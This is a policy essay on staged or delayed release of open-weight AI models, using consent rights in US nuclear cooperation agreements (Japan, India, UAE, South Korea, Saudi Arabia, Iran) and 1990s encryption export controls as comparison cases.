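The French developer Mistral offered its model Mistral Large 4 through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It published them on 29 October, two days later than the date given in Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Mistral therefore held the weights back for 23 days, far less than the 12 to 24 weeks favoured in Landolt and colleagues' game for a different model.

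Cybersecurity experts and government authorities were to test a less restricted version before the public release. Mistral announced this testing and the release date together, which suggests that the testers could advise on the release but not block it. By Mistral's own measurement, reported by news.at, the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. A high refusal rate in the published model doesn't show that the refusals would survive retraining, which Toh and Jain want to test.

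Elon Musk's company xAI appears to have missed the date Musk gave for releasing the weights of Grok 3. When xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, he said that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). In February 2026 he repeated the promise, answering "Yes" when someone asked whether xAI would open Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, an undated summary of an online discussion, describes the model as still mainly available through xAI's own services. That summary is a weak source and doesn't rule out a later release.

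TechBriefly describes xAI's usual practice as openly releasing an older model once its successor has stabilised. Tying the delay to the company's own progress protects its newest product but has little to do with danger. A model that is a generation old can still help someone attack a power company that hasn't repaired its software. The delay would be easier to justify if it depended on how much of that repair work defenders had completed.

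Even a release that arrives on time may be less open than users expect, because some developers attach licence terms that mainly protect their revenue. Mistral lets companies retrain and use its model commercially, but requires a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. xAI's custom licence for Grok 2.5 limited commercial derivatives, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

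### Designs between states

None of these designs binds a developer in another country. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, addresses this problem. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that member states commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Members would exert pressure mainly through their control over advanced chips, which they could deny to states that don't comply.

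In O'Keefe's proposal, states rather than models move from one stage to the next. A country that accepts the rules gains access to benefits and hardware, and the members who control the supply decide whether it has done enough. O'Keefe outlines the bargain but does not draft a treaty, leaving open how long the commitments would last, when the members would review them and how a state could leave. These terms would matter greatly to a country that built its hospitals and industry around shared systems, because the suppliers could later accuse it of breaking the rules and cut it off.

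Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI much smarter than people, wrote treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor smaller runs down to a much lower level, and track AI chips to verify compliance. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing AI applications, so the treaty would mostly restrict the creation of new capabilities rather than access to existing ones.

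The draft has no end date, so the restraint continues unless the parties change it. A technical body would update the thresholds as training methods improve. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a formula familiar from arms control treaties. During that year, it would have to help inspectors certify that it couldn't build dangerous AI after leaving.

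Without that last condition, a state could gather chips and expertise as a member, give notice, and start a large training run the day its obligations ended. But a government that wants to leave to do this has little reason to help inspectors prevent it, so the condition would work only if the remaining members were willing to enforce it.

The unlimited term may also make the treaty harder to sign. If Koremenos is right that states prefer limited terms when they don't know who will gain, the United States and China might find a five-year term easier to accept. The drafters have a reason to resist a limited term, because if a restraint on building dangerous AI lapses when negotiators miss a deadline, a single training run could do damage that no later treaty can repair. A possible compromise is a fixed schedule of reviews, with the limits staying in force if a review ends in deadlock.

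### Would release add much to the danger?

People who favour open release can object that Toh and Jain's formula leaves out marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and ordinary software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that this is the relevant quantity. By this standard, critics need to show both that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email and that open weights lead to more successful fraud than criminals would commit anyway.

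Kapoor and colleagues set out how to assess the added risk from open models. The assessor names a specific threat, establishes how serious it is without open models, and examines how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the additional harm, and states the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that many had skipped some of the steps. They accept that open image models have made it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people, and they don't conclude that open models are harmless.

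The argument is strong when an equivalent model is already public. In 2025, Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 partly because the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's downloadable model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a general capability index that July. If R1 was also as useful for making weapons, Anthropic's restrictions protected the public very little. But a general index mostly measures other skills, and Anthropic hadn't published the specific tests and thresholds behind its decision, so the comparison doesn't establish whether R1 was as useful for that purpose.

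One reply is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes attacks 5 percent more damaging than they were with the models already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, yet after ten releases attacks are 63 percent more damaging. An assessor who updates the baseline every time will miss the cumulative increase. To detect it, assessors would have to keep the baseline fixed for several years or add up the effects of successive releases.

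Another reply concerns who has to supply the evidence. Researchers can often measure marginal harm only after criminals have used a model, and by then nobody can recall the weights. If a serious harm is plausible, waiting for critics to prove it may therefore mean waiting until it has happened. But critics can imagine some harm from almost any capable model, and a developer that had to disprove all of them would never publish anything. How much proof to demand should probably depend on how bad the plausible harm is and on whether comparable weights are already public.

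According to Toh and Jain, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration struck a similar balance in 2024. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor the risks and act as capabilities grew. Because it was judging much weaker models than those of 2026, its finding on the evidence is now less reliable than its recommendation to monitor the risks.

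### Scrutiny and the needs of defenders

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model without asking permission. They can look at its internal workings, retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Researchers who can only use a model hosted by its developer can do much less, and the developer may change or withdraw it halfway through a study. Solaiman notes that researchers used an API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. But they can't study much of a model's inner structure this way.

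As a partial substitute, Shevlane proposes that researchers upload tools for analysing a model, which the developer would run before sending back the results, or that trusted researchers receive deeper access on the condition that they don't share anything useful for copying the model. Toh and Jain likewise require access for auditors in both of their upper tiers. This could preserve much of the scientific value, but it would preserve less of the independence, because a developer that picks its own auditors can leave out the ones most likely to embarrass it. To keep the audits independent, an outside body would have to choose the auditors.

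Defenders have a more practical reason to want the weights. A hospital may be unable to send patient records or a map of its computer network to an American company. With open weights, it can keep that information on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw the model during an attack. Toh and Jain also mention that small language communities can adapt an open model when no company finds their market worth serving.

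How many defenders benefit depends on the model's size. All of Mistral's examples for running Large 4 use eight graphics processors, so an ordinary small hospital could not run it itself. It would need a hosting company, which would need a commercial licence from Mistral. Open release of a very large model therefore helps universities, security firms and big hospitals first.

The opposing argument, from Landolt and colleagues' game, is that defenders lose their head start if attackers get the new model at the same time. That is a good reason to give defenders access first, but not to give it only to the largest ones. A hospital that isn't on the list gets neither the weights nor the head start. Before deciding to withhold a model, a developer could at least give access to the security firms that small hospitals hire.

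Few studies have measured the wider economic benefits of open-weight models, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run. This estimate is a doubtful guide to open-weight models, because users of ordinary open-source software can normally read and correct the code, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way.

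### Who holds the power to refuse

The objection to staged designs that is hardest to answer is that somebody has to decide who gets access. Solaiman warns that the few companies able to build powerful systems already influence how those systems behave and what researchers study. Many of these companies are in Western countries, although people use their systems everywhere. A developer that also selects the approved users can favour its customers, shut out competitors and cut off critics. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that access for vetted researchers reduces this concentration without eliminating it.

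Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. An open release can make collective control harder, because a community cannot enforce a common rule on a file that everyone has. Governments could instead regulate how developers grant access, or elected and civil society bodies could set the rules.

His second reply is that people who are already powerful may gain the most from open technology. Making handcuffs widely available doesn't give everyone the power of arrest, because only the police have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, but an employee can't simply start monitoring the boss.

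These are good answers to the claim that open release makes power equal, but they are less convincing to someone who wants protection from a particular gatekeeper. A newspaper that loses its access after criticising a developer can switch to an open model, even if the developer remains much more powerful. Under a staged design, the newspaper would have to persuade the developer to change its mind or hope that a competitor would grant it access.

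Commercial interests don't settle the dispute either. When executives at American AI companies warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed their arguments as self-serving, according to Cybernews. But Mistral has a commercial interest too, because it markets itself partly on the openness of its models.

Giving the consent right to a government does not solve the problem, since a government can also punish critics or favour domestic companies. A staged design could reduce the danger by allowing appeals to a body that neither the developer nor the government controls. The newspaper could then appeal, although it would still be without the model while it waited for a decision.

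## Case histories: consent and review in nuclear cooperation

Governments have used consent rights in civilian nuclear trade for decades. The United States has 26 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The agreements differ in how often a partner has to ask for consent, what evidence the United States uses to decide, and what happens if it doesn't decide.

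### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in long series of centrifuges, and the same technology can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, some research reactors use up to 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent.

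Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than their enrichment percentages suggest. In natural uranium, 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 140. It removes another 105 to reach 20 percent, and only another 27 to reach 90 percent.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, each kilogram of uranium-235 in the product takes about 144 units at 5 percent enrichment, 192 at 20 percent and 214 at 90 percent. So a country with a stock at 5 percent has already done about two thirds of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and one with a stock at 20 percent has done about nine tenths.

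A 5 percent enrichment limit restricts how operators use a plant, but they still own most of what they would need to enrich further. The limit is useful mainly if inspectors would notice a breach in time for other governments to react. Secret plants are even harder to detect, because centrifuges fit into small buildings or underground sites. Reprocessing is also sensitive, because it extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and plutonium can fuel a bomb. Neither enrichment nor reprocessing leads automatically to a weapon. PBS notes that a country also has to master other techniques, such as setting off high explosives at precisely the same time.

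### How Section 123 works

Before American companies can export reactors, major reactor parts or reactor fuel, the Atomic Energy Act requires a framework agreement with the buyer's government. People call it a 123 agreement, after the section of the Act that governs it. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, set out the nine conditions for a partner without nuclear weapons:

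- Safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), continue permanently on everything the United States transfers.
- The partner accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material from elsewhere.
- The partner uses nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose.
- The United States may demand its material and equipment back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks off its safeguards agreement.
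- The partner needs American consent before passing material or restricted information to anyone else, which the agreements call retransfer.
- The partner keeps the material physically secure.
- The partner needs American consent before enriching or reprocessing the material.
- The United States approves in advance where the partner stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- The same conditions apply to anything the partner builds with sensitive technology it received.

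The Act requires partners to get American consent before they enrich American uranium or any uranium that passes through a plant containing American technology. It does not require them to give up enrichment, and a country that enriches its own uranium with its own machines doesn't need consent. Similarly, a consent right over one developer's AI model doesn't cover models that others build without it.

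After a 123 agreement is signed, each export still needs a separate licence or other authorisation, and a partner that wants to enrich or reprocess nuclear material needs a further approval called a subsequent arrangement. Before approving one, the Secretary of Energy must publish a finding that the arrangement won't harm American security and then wait at least 15 days. If any of several agencies thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to the spread of nuclear weapons, the Secretary of State must first write an assessment.

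For reprocessing at newer plants, the Act requires officials to consider above all whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the partner could turn the material into a bomb. This "timely warning" test is useful because it doesn't depend on guessing the partner's intentions. A similar test for AI would be whether a developer would notice misuse soon enough to do something about it. Access through the developer's servers might pass, but published weights would fail because the developer can't withdraw them.

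The right to demand return is probably weaker than it looks, because a government can count returned fuel rods but can't take back what engineers learned while they had them. The Act also requires the United States to stop exports after serious violations, but the president can waive this unless Congress passes a resolution against the waiver.

Congress can attach its own conditions to an agreement. In 1985 it approved the first agreement with China but barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the items peacefully and reported on China's nonproliferation policies. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended cooperation and required a further certification. President Clinton signed the required documents in January 1998, and the agreement could operate from that March, more than twelve years after Congress approved it.

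### Four ways to write a consent right

The United States at first gave Japan consent case by case. In August 1978 the Energy Department notified Congress of a Japanese request to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing, which became the first subsequent arrangement the United States approved. The United States and Japan made similar arrangements for ten years. In 1988 a revised agreement replaced them with 30 years of advance consent for shipments to Europe, and a separate 30-year consent covered shipping the plutonium back to Japan by sea. Kerr and Nikitin describe the change as controversial, but Congress did not block it.

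American officials sensibly judged a series of individual shipments before giving up the right to judge each one. But they then gave permission for 30 years, which is a long time to rely on one judgement. The administration that took office in 2001 inherited that permission with 17 years left to run. The agreement's initial term ended in July 2018, but the agreement, and with it the permission, stays in force until one government ends it.

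India's agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2008, makes advance consent conditional. Kerr and Nikitin report that India may reprocess material it receives under the agreement only in a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. In July 2010 the two governments agreed on procedures for two such plants, including arrangements for American officials to inspect their physical security. Congress had 30 days of continuous session to object and didn't. India needs a new arrangement to use any further plant.

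An outsider can check this condition, because the plant either exists under safeguards or doesn't. The two governments would have argued over the meaning of a condition such as "India must act responsibly." The agreement has probably had little practical effect, though. Its supporters predicted that American companies would sell reactors to India, but the Arms Control Association points out that none has done so since 2008.

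The United Arab Emirates made the strongest commitments. In its 2009 agreement it promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory. It also promised that, before receiving any exports, it would bring into force an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets IAEA inspectors visit more places and investigate activities that a government hasn't declared. If the UAE enriches or reprocesses, the United States can end cooperation and demand its material back. American officials called these terms the "gold standard", but in 2013 the Obama administration decided not to require them of every partner. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a preamble statement that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel abroad.

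The UAE's promise has no scheduled review, but the UAE can request talks on amending its agreement if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the United States agreed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of other countries in the region. A loose agreement with one country can therefore weaken a strict agreement with another, even without new evidence about the second country.

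South Korea's 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States allows it to enrich uranium to below 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments agrees. In 2011 the two countries had begun a ten-year joint fuel-cycle study, which examined whether pyroprocessing, a form of reprocessing, was practical, economical and safe enough against diversion to weapons. The study and the commission gave South Korea a standing way to argue for permission, but did not guarantee that permission would be given.

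For ten years the United States opposed South Korea's use of the enrichment option. Trump reversed that position in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean programme that will not use American enrichment technology, according to the Arms Control Association. A government holding a consent right can therefore refuse for a decade, and a new government with a different view can quickly reverse that refusal. The agreement runs until November 2035 and then renews automatically every five years.

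| Partner | Form of consent | What a partner has to do first | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1988 | Advance, for 30 years | Meet the conditions of the agreement | The agreement continues until one side ends it |
| India, 2008 | Advance, for named plants | Build a new plant under IAEA safeguards | No reprocessing of covered material elsewhere |
| UAE, 2009 | None, because the UAE gave up the activity | Obtain an amendment | The ban continues |
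| South Korea, 2015 | Through a joint commission | Persuade the United States | No enrichment of covered uranium |

### The US-Saudi agreement, clause by clause

Saudi Arabia once seemed ready to follow the UAE. In a nonbinding 2008 memorandum, it said it intended to buy fuel on the world market instead of enriching uranium. It later decided it wanted the whole fuel cycle, and talks with the United States stalled for more than a decade over enrichment and the Additional Protocol. The 30-year agreement that the two countries' energy ministers signed in July 2026 drops the American demands on both.

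The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, quotes its main clauses. The first calls for a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study, due to start as soon as the agreement takes effect. The study team will look for suitable ways to enrich uranium and for technologies that the United States could develop at home and deploy in Saudi Arabia. It must also consider proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could apply safeguards. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes the study as a feasibility study of whether enrichment would pay. Whether enrichment would be safe is a different question, and a team that spends two years designing a plant may find it hard to recommend against one. The public doesn't know who will be on the team.

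Once the study is finished, Saudi Arabia may enrich covered uranium only if both governments agree in writing, so the restraint continues if they disagree. They would also have to discuss any transfer of sensitive technology and complete the approvals their own laws require. On paper, the United States keeps a full right to refuse.

The timing may matter as much as the right. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026 and the study lasts exactly two years, it will end in December 2028, a month before the next American president takes office. The outgoing administration could sign immediately or leave the decision to its successor, which would be relying on a study it didn't commission.

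If the governments do agree and the plant uses American technology, it may enrich uranium only to 5 percent. The governments have to complete a second study, devoted to the higher level, before raising the limit to as much as 20 percent. A separate review makes sense because, by the calculation above, enriching from 5 to 20 percent completes about two thirds of the work that remains to reach weapons grade. But the published clauses contain no test like "timely warning" for either study. They list what the study team should consider without specifying any finding that would rule out a plant.

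Several important terms are known only from press reports. A memorandum from Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Energy Secretary Chris Wright mentions two side letters, which the administration showed to Congress but has kept classified. Some of the reported terms may be in those letters.

| Subject | Published documents | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a plant | The two governments will develop arrangements later | The United States would build and run a "black box" plant, keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges |
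| If the study doesn't support an American plant | No enrichment of covered uranium without written agreement | After ten years, Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another supplier |
| Suppliers | Saudi Arabia will work with qualified suppliers, which can include any company both sides approve | A side letter gives American companies some form of exclusivity |

If The Wall Street Journal's report of the ten-year wait is right, an American refusal would delay Saudi Arabia less the later it came. If the ten years run from December 2026, which the reports don't establish, a refusal in 2029 would mean waiting seven more years, and a refusal in 2035 only one. Saudi Arabia would therefore have less and less reason to offer anything for American approval, unless American centrifuges were much better than the alternatives.

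The wait could even push the United States towards approval. The Arms Control Association expects that a plant built without American help would fall outside the agreement's extra inspections, so an American president's refusal might lead to a less closely monitored plant a few years later. An AI developer could face the same problem if it refuses a customer who will soon be able to download an equivalent model and run it unmonitored.

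A Saudi promise not to enrich uranium for ten years looks like a concession to Saudi Arabia when compared with the UAE's promise. But it would restrict Saudi Arabia more than having no agreement, because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty allows the country to enrich now under ordinary safeguards.

### The case for the agreement, and against it

The administration's public case is partly commercial. In *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) promises exports, jobs and a partnership worth many billions of dollars. Rubio adds the strategic argument that China or Russia may build the Saudi programme if American companies don't. This parallels the argument that withholding an AI model only sends customers to a rival.

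Officials have been less consistent about enrichment. Wright told Fox News in November 2025 that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, although Arms Control Today notes that he may have meant only that month's joint declaration. Trump has also said that the agreement doesn't allow enrichment. A more precise official memo, described by Bond (2026), acknowledges a legal pathway for fuel-cycle cooperation but stresses that the United States has no duty to transfer any technology. That fits the published text, which neither allows enrichment now nor rules it out later.

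Most of the dispute concerns inspections. The agreement comes with a special safeguards agreement for the sites where the two countries cooperate, instead of an Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a description of each building there, a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities and yearly updates. Inspectors can enter with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on site. The IAEA's board must approve these arrangements before cooperation begins. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, considers the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

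The Arms Control Association objects that these inspections would help to detect Saudi Arabia diverting material from a joint plant, but would not cover a secret plant that a government seeking a bomb could build elsewhere. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments have promised only to consult the IAEA about what to do next. Iraq's secret programme was the reason for creating the Additional Protocol. The objection is strong, especially because Saudi leaders have said they would seek a bomb if Iran got one.

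The association also doubts that a black-box plant would keep its technology secret. Saudi regulators might need technical details to license the plant, and information could leak during the study. If relations broke down, Saudi Arabia could seize the building.

Its reply to the argument about China and Russia is less conclusive. Neither country has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, despite years of nuclear cooperation. The main supplier countries' guidelines discourage such transfers, and Russia prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole lifetime. So the American refusal seems to have delayed Saudi enrichment by more than rival suppliers have sped it up. But the guidelines aren't binding, and Russia or China might behave differently if they had to provide enrichment technology to win the reactor contract.

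The condition that has most threatened the agreement is one that Trump set outside its text. On 23 July, the day after announcing the deal, he wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries recognised Israel. The Biden administration had made the same link in its talks. Saudi Arabia has long refused to join without a clear path to a Palestinian state. Linking issues in this way is ordinary diplomacy, but it is also an example of the hold-up problem from the theory of consent rights, because recognising Israel would not make a centrifuge plant safer.

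### Congress and the clock

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, but the 90-day review did not begin until 14 September, when the Senate returned from its summer break. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency gives the last day of the review as 13 December, while the Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI, gives 14 December. Because this is an ordinary agreement without exemptions, it can take effect unless Congress blocks it before the review ends.

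The deal was hard for its opponents to block. Democratic Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced their resolution on 15 October, and the committee could hold it for 45 days before they could bring it to a vote. Congressional aides expected a close result in the Senate, where some Republicans also had doubts. One of them, John Kennedy of Louisiana, called the idea of a purely peaceful Saudi programme "an adorable thought". But Merkley conceded that the House could not vote before the deadline, and Trump could veto the resolution even if both chambers passed it. The Senate vote was still pending on 4 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

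Opponents could win the Senate vote and still fail to stop the agreement. The calendar also helped its supporters. If Congress adjourns for good before the 90 days are over, the count restarts in the next Congress, which Democrats will control from January. Submitting the agreement about three weeks later would probably have pushed the review into that Congress and could have given the decision to different reviewers.

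Even after the deadline, the agreement takes effect only when the two governments exchange diplomatic letters, so Trump could still wait for Saudi Arabia to meet his condition. A later Congress could also restrict exports by law, as Congress did with China, but that would take a new majority and possibly enough votes to override a veto. The China law, by contrast, required the president to act before trade could begin.

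Republican and Democratic senators asked the administration in September to declassify the side letters, and it refused. Merkley, who has read them, says he sees no reason for the secrecy but can't explain why without revealing what they contain. The secrecy weakens the review because outside experts can't check the terms that may decide whether the American consent right lasts thirty years or ten.

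### Iran: limits that ended on a date

The 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, relied on dates instead of a new decision to open each stage. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its main partners were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The limits were due to end in steps:

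| Measure | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms sales | 5 years | 2020 |
| UN restrictions on ballistic missile activity | 8 years | 2023 |
| Cap of 5,060 older centrifuges for enrichment | 10 years | 2026 |
| Enrichment only to 3.67 percent, with a stock of at most 300 kg | 15 years | 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | 2041 |

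A Joint Commission of all the participants supervised the deal. It could review complaints, and five of its eight members could require Iran to admit inspectors to a disputed site, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. But the commission could not extend the limits, so the enrichment cap would have ended in 2031 even if inspectors still had serious doubts about Iran. A favourable IAEA finding could bring forward some of the sanctions relief and the end of the missile restrictions, but no finding could delay them.

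The fixed end dates in the Iran nuclear deal gave Iran certainty, which a country that distrusts the reviewers may value more than a shorter restraint. Iran was very unlikely to accept a deal that let the United States extend the limits whenever it was still worried. Critics replied that Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire and could then legally build a large enrichment programme. Both arguments are reasonable, because a fixed end date protects the restricted party from endless refusal but also ends the other side's protection even if the evidence at that point is worrying.

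The sanctions had a very different default. Any participant could complain of a serious breach and, if talks failed, notify the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The negotiators had thus let any permanent member use its veto, which usually blocks sanctions, to restore them, and Iran's friends on the Council could not prevent this.

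Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, with more than seven years left on the centrifuge cap. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, so he didn't need the Senate's approval to leave. Iran was complying at the time, as the Arms Control Association points out. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it suspended the Additional Protocol and enriched uranium to 60 percent, ten years before the 3.67 percent cap was due to end.

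The right of France, Germany and the United Kingdom to restore UN sanctions on Iran would have expired on 18 October 2025. They offered to postpone that date in return for renewed inspections and talks, but without an agreement they had to use the right before it expired. They started the process on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China denied that this was legal. An expiry date on a power to restrict can force its holder to act earlier than it would like.

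The Saudi agreement may make another Iran deal harder to reach. Trump wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, while Saudi Arabia might get its own enrichment plant after a two-year study. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran was less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia didn't have to.

### What a few negotiated cases cannot prove

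The effect of each agreement is hard to measure because both governments chose to sign it. The UAE has not built an enrichment plant since promising not to in 2009, but it may never have intended to build one, in which case the promise changed little. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option of enrichment and refused the same terms. Strict terms may look effective partly because the countries that accept them are the ones least likely to pursue enrichment anyway.

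Japan and South Korea have not built nuclear weapons, but the American consent right over their fuel is only one possible reason. Both also depend on American military protection and belong to the Nonproliferation Treaty. India's case doesn't help separate these reasons, because India already had nuclear weapons when it signed its current cooperation agreement with the United States. The cases also influence one another. The UAE's agreement refers to the terms its neighbours receive, and Iran's negotiators watch what terms Saudi Arabia gets.

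The United States left the Iran deal long before the main nuclear limits were due to end, so nobody knows whether Iran would have expanded its programme peacefully, raced for a bomb or accepted an extension. The deal's collapse is therefore poor evidence for or against fixed expiry dates, though it is good evidence that a change of government can end a restraint early.

The physical differences limit the comparison with AI even further. A country that wants to enrich uranium has to obtain specialised machines, install them and run them for months, and inspectors can look for each step. Copying model weights takes a connection and enough storage. Rules about who decides, on what evidence and by when can carry over from nuclear agreements to AI, but a refusal probably won't cause years of delay as it did in these cases.

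## Case histories: encryption, satellite services and pathogen research

People can copy software, correct for degraded satellite signals and publish laboratory methods, so all three are harder to withhold than centrifuges. Governments and scientists have still restricted access to them, usually with a planned end date or review.

### What a limit on key length restrains

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys are possible, because each extra bit doubles the count. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works. This is how long that could take on a machine that tests 100 billion keys per second:

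| Key length | Possible keys | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 8 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | Nearly 6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

The US government wanted its agencies to be able to read foreign messages, so until 1996 exporters of ordinary commercial software could usually sell abroad only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A cap on key length, like a cap on uranium enrichment, allows anything up to a fixed level. It differs in that a key of a given length protects less every year as computers get faster. By July 1998 the export limit had risen to 56 bits. That month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a machine it had built for under $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

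### A permission that could lapse

On 30 December 1996 the US government moved most encryption from the weapons export rules to the Commerce Department's control. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept only encryption designed or adapted for military use on the munitions list. Under Commerce's rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a company could export products using DES, the 56-bit method that was then the US government's standard, or encryption of similar strength, if it committed to building or marketing "recoverable" products and helping build the system to support them.

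A product is recoverable if someone other than the user, such as a company that stores spare keys, can unlock its messages. Police with a court order could then read them regardless of the key's length. The government hoped key recovery would become normal within two years, after which key length would matter much less.

The permission ran from the start of 1997 to the end of 1998. Each exporter submitted a plan with milestones and had to renew its permission every six months, and officials could refuse renewal if the company had fallen behind. Unlike the usual temporary restraint, which expires and leaves fewer limits, this arrangement would return to the stricter limit if nobody acted.

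This gave officials leverage on paper, because a company that had built a product line around 56-bit exports risked losing it, but carrying out the threat would mostly have sent foreign customers to foreign suppliers. The six-month checks could show whether a company was keeping its promise, but not whether 56-bit exports had made it harder to catch criminals or spies, which a review of the restraint needed to measure. Individual companies and officials handled the renewals between themselves, so there is little public evidence of how strictly anyone applied the milestones.

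The government began to relax its controls before the term ended. On 22 September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed exports of non-recoverable products with keys of any length to banks in specified countries. This approved a class of users in advance, and banks were a sensible class to begin with because governments can usually obtain their records through the courts. The rule also incorporated public comments on the 1996 rule, nearly 21 months after that rule appeared.

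The Bureau of Export Administration's second *Encryption Items* rule (1998) came out on 31 December, the last day of the two-year permission. It let companies export 56-bit products to nearly every country after a single technical review, without promising key recovery. The government met its deadline and widened access, but it had not obtained the key recovery it had asked for in return.

The main liberalisation followed on 14 January 2000, when companies were allowed to sell products with keys of any length to businesses and individuals in most countries after one technical review. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. The Federal Register (2000) also records the end of controls on 64-bit mass-market products, which the United States had agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. EPIC's *Revised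 U.S. Encryption Export Control* reproduces the policy's official aims, which included privacy, electronic commerce, law enforcement and, for American companies, "new opportunities to sell their products in the global marketplace".

### Why the limit gave way

Strong encryption was available abroad before the bargain began, so the replication lag was zero for anyone who looked for it. Researchers in Zurich published IDEA, an encryption method with a 128-bit key, in 1991. In June 1999, a survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

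American code was also leaving the country legally. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP had been circulating since 1991. The export rules covered encryption code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book, so PGP's supporters printed the code, carried the books to Europe, scanned the pages and rebuilt the program there.

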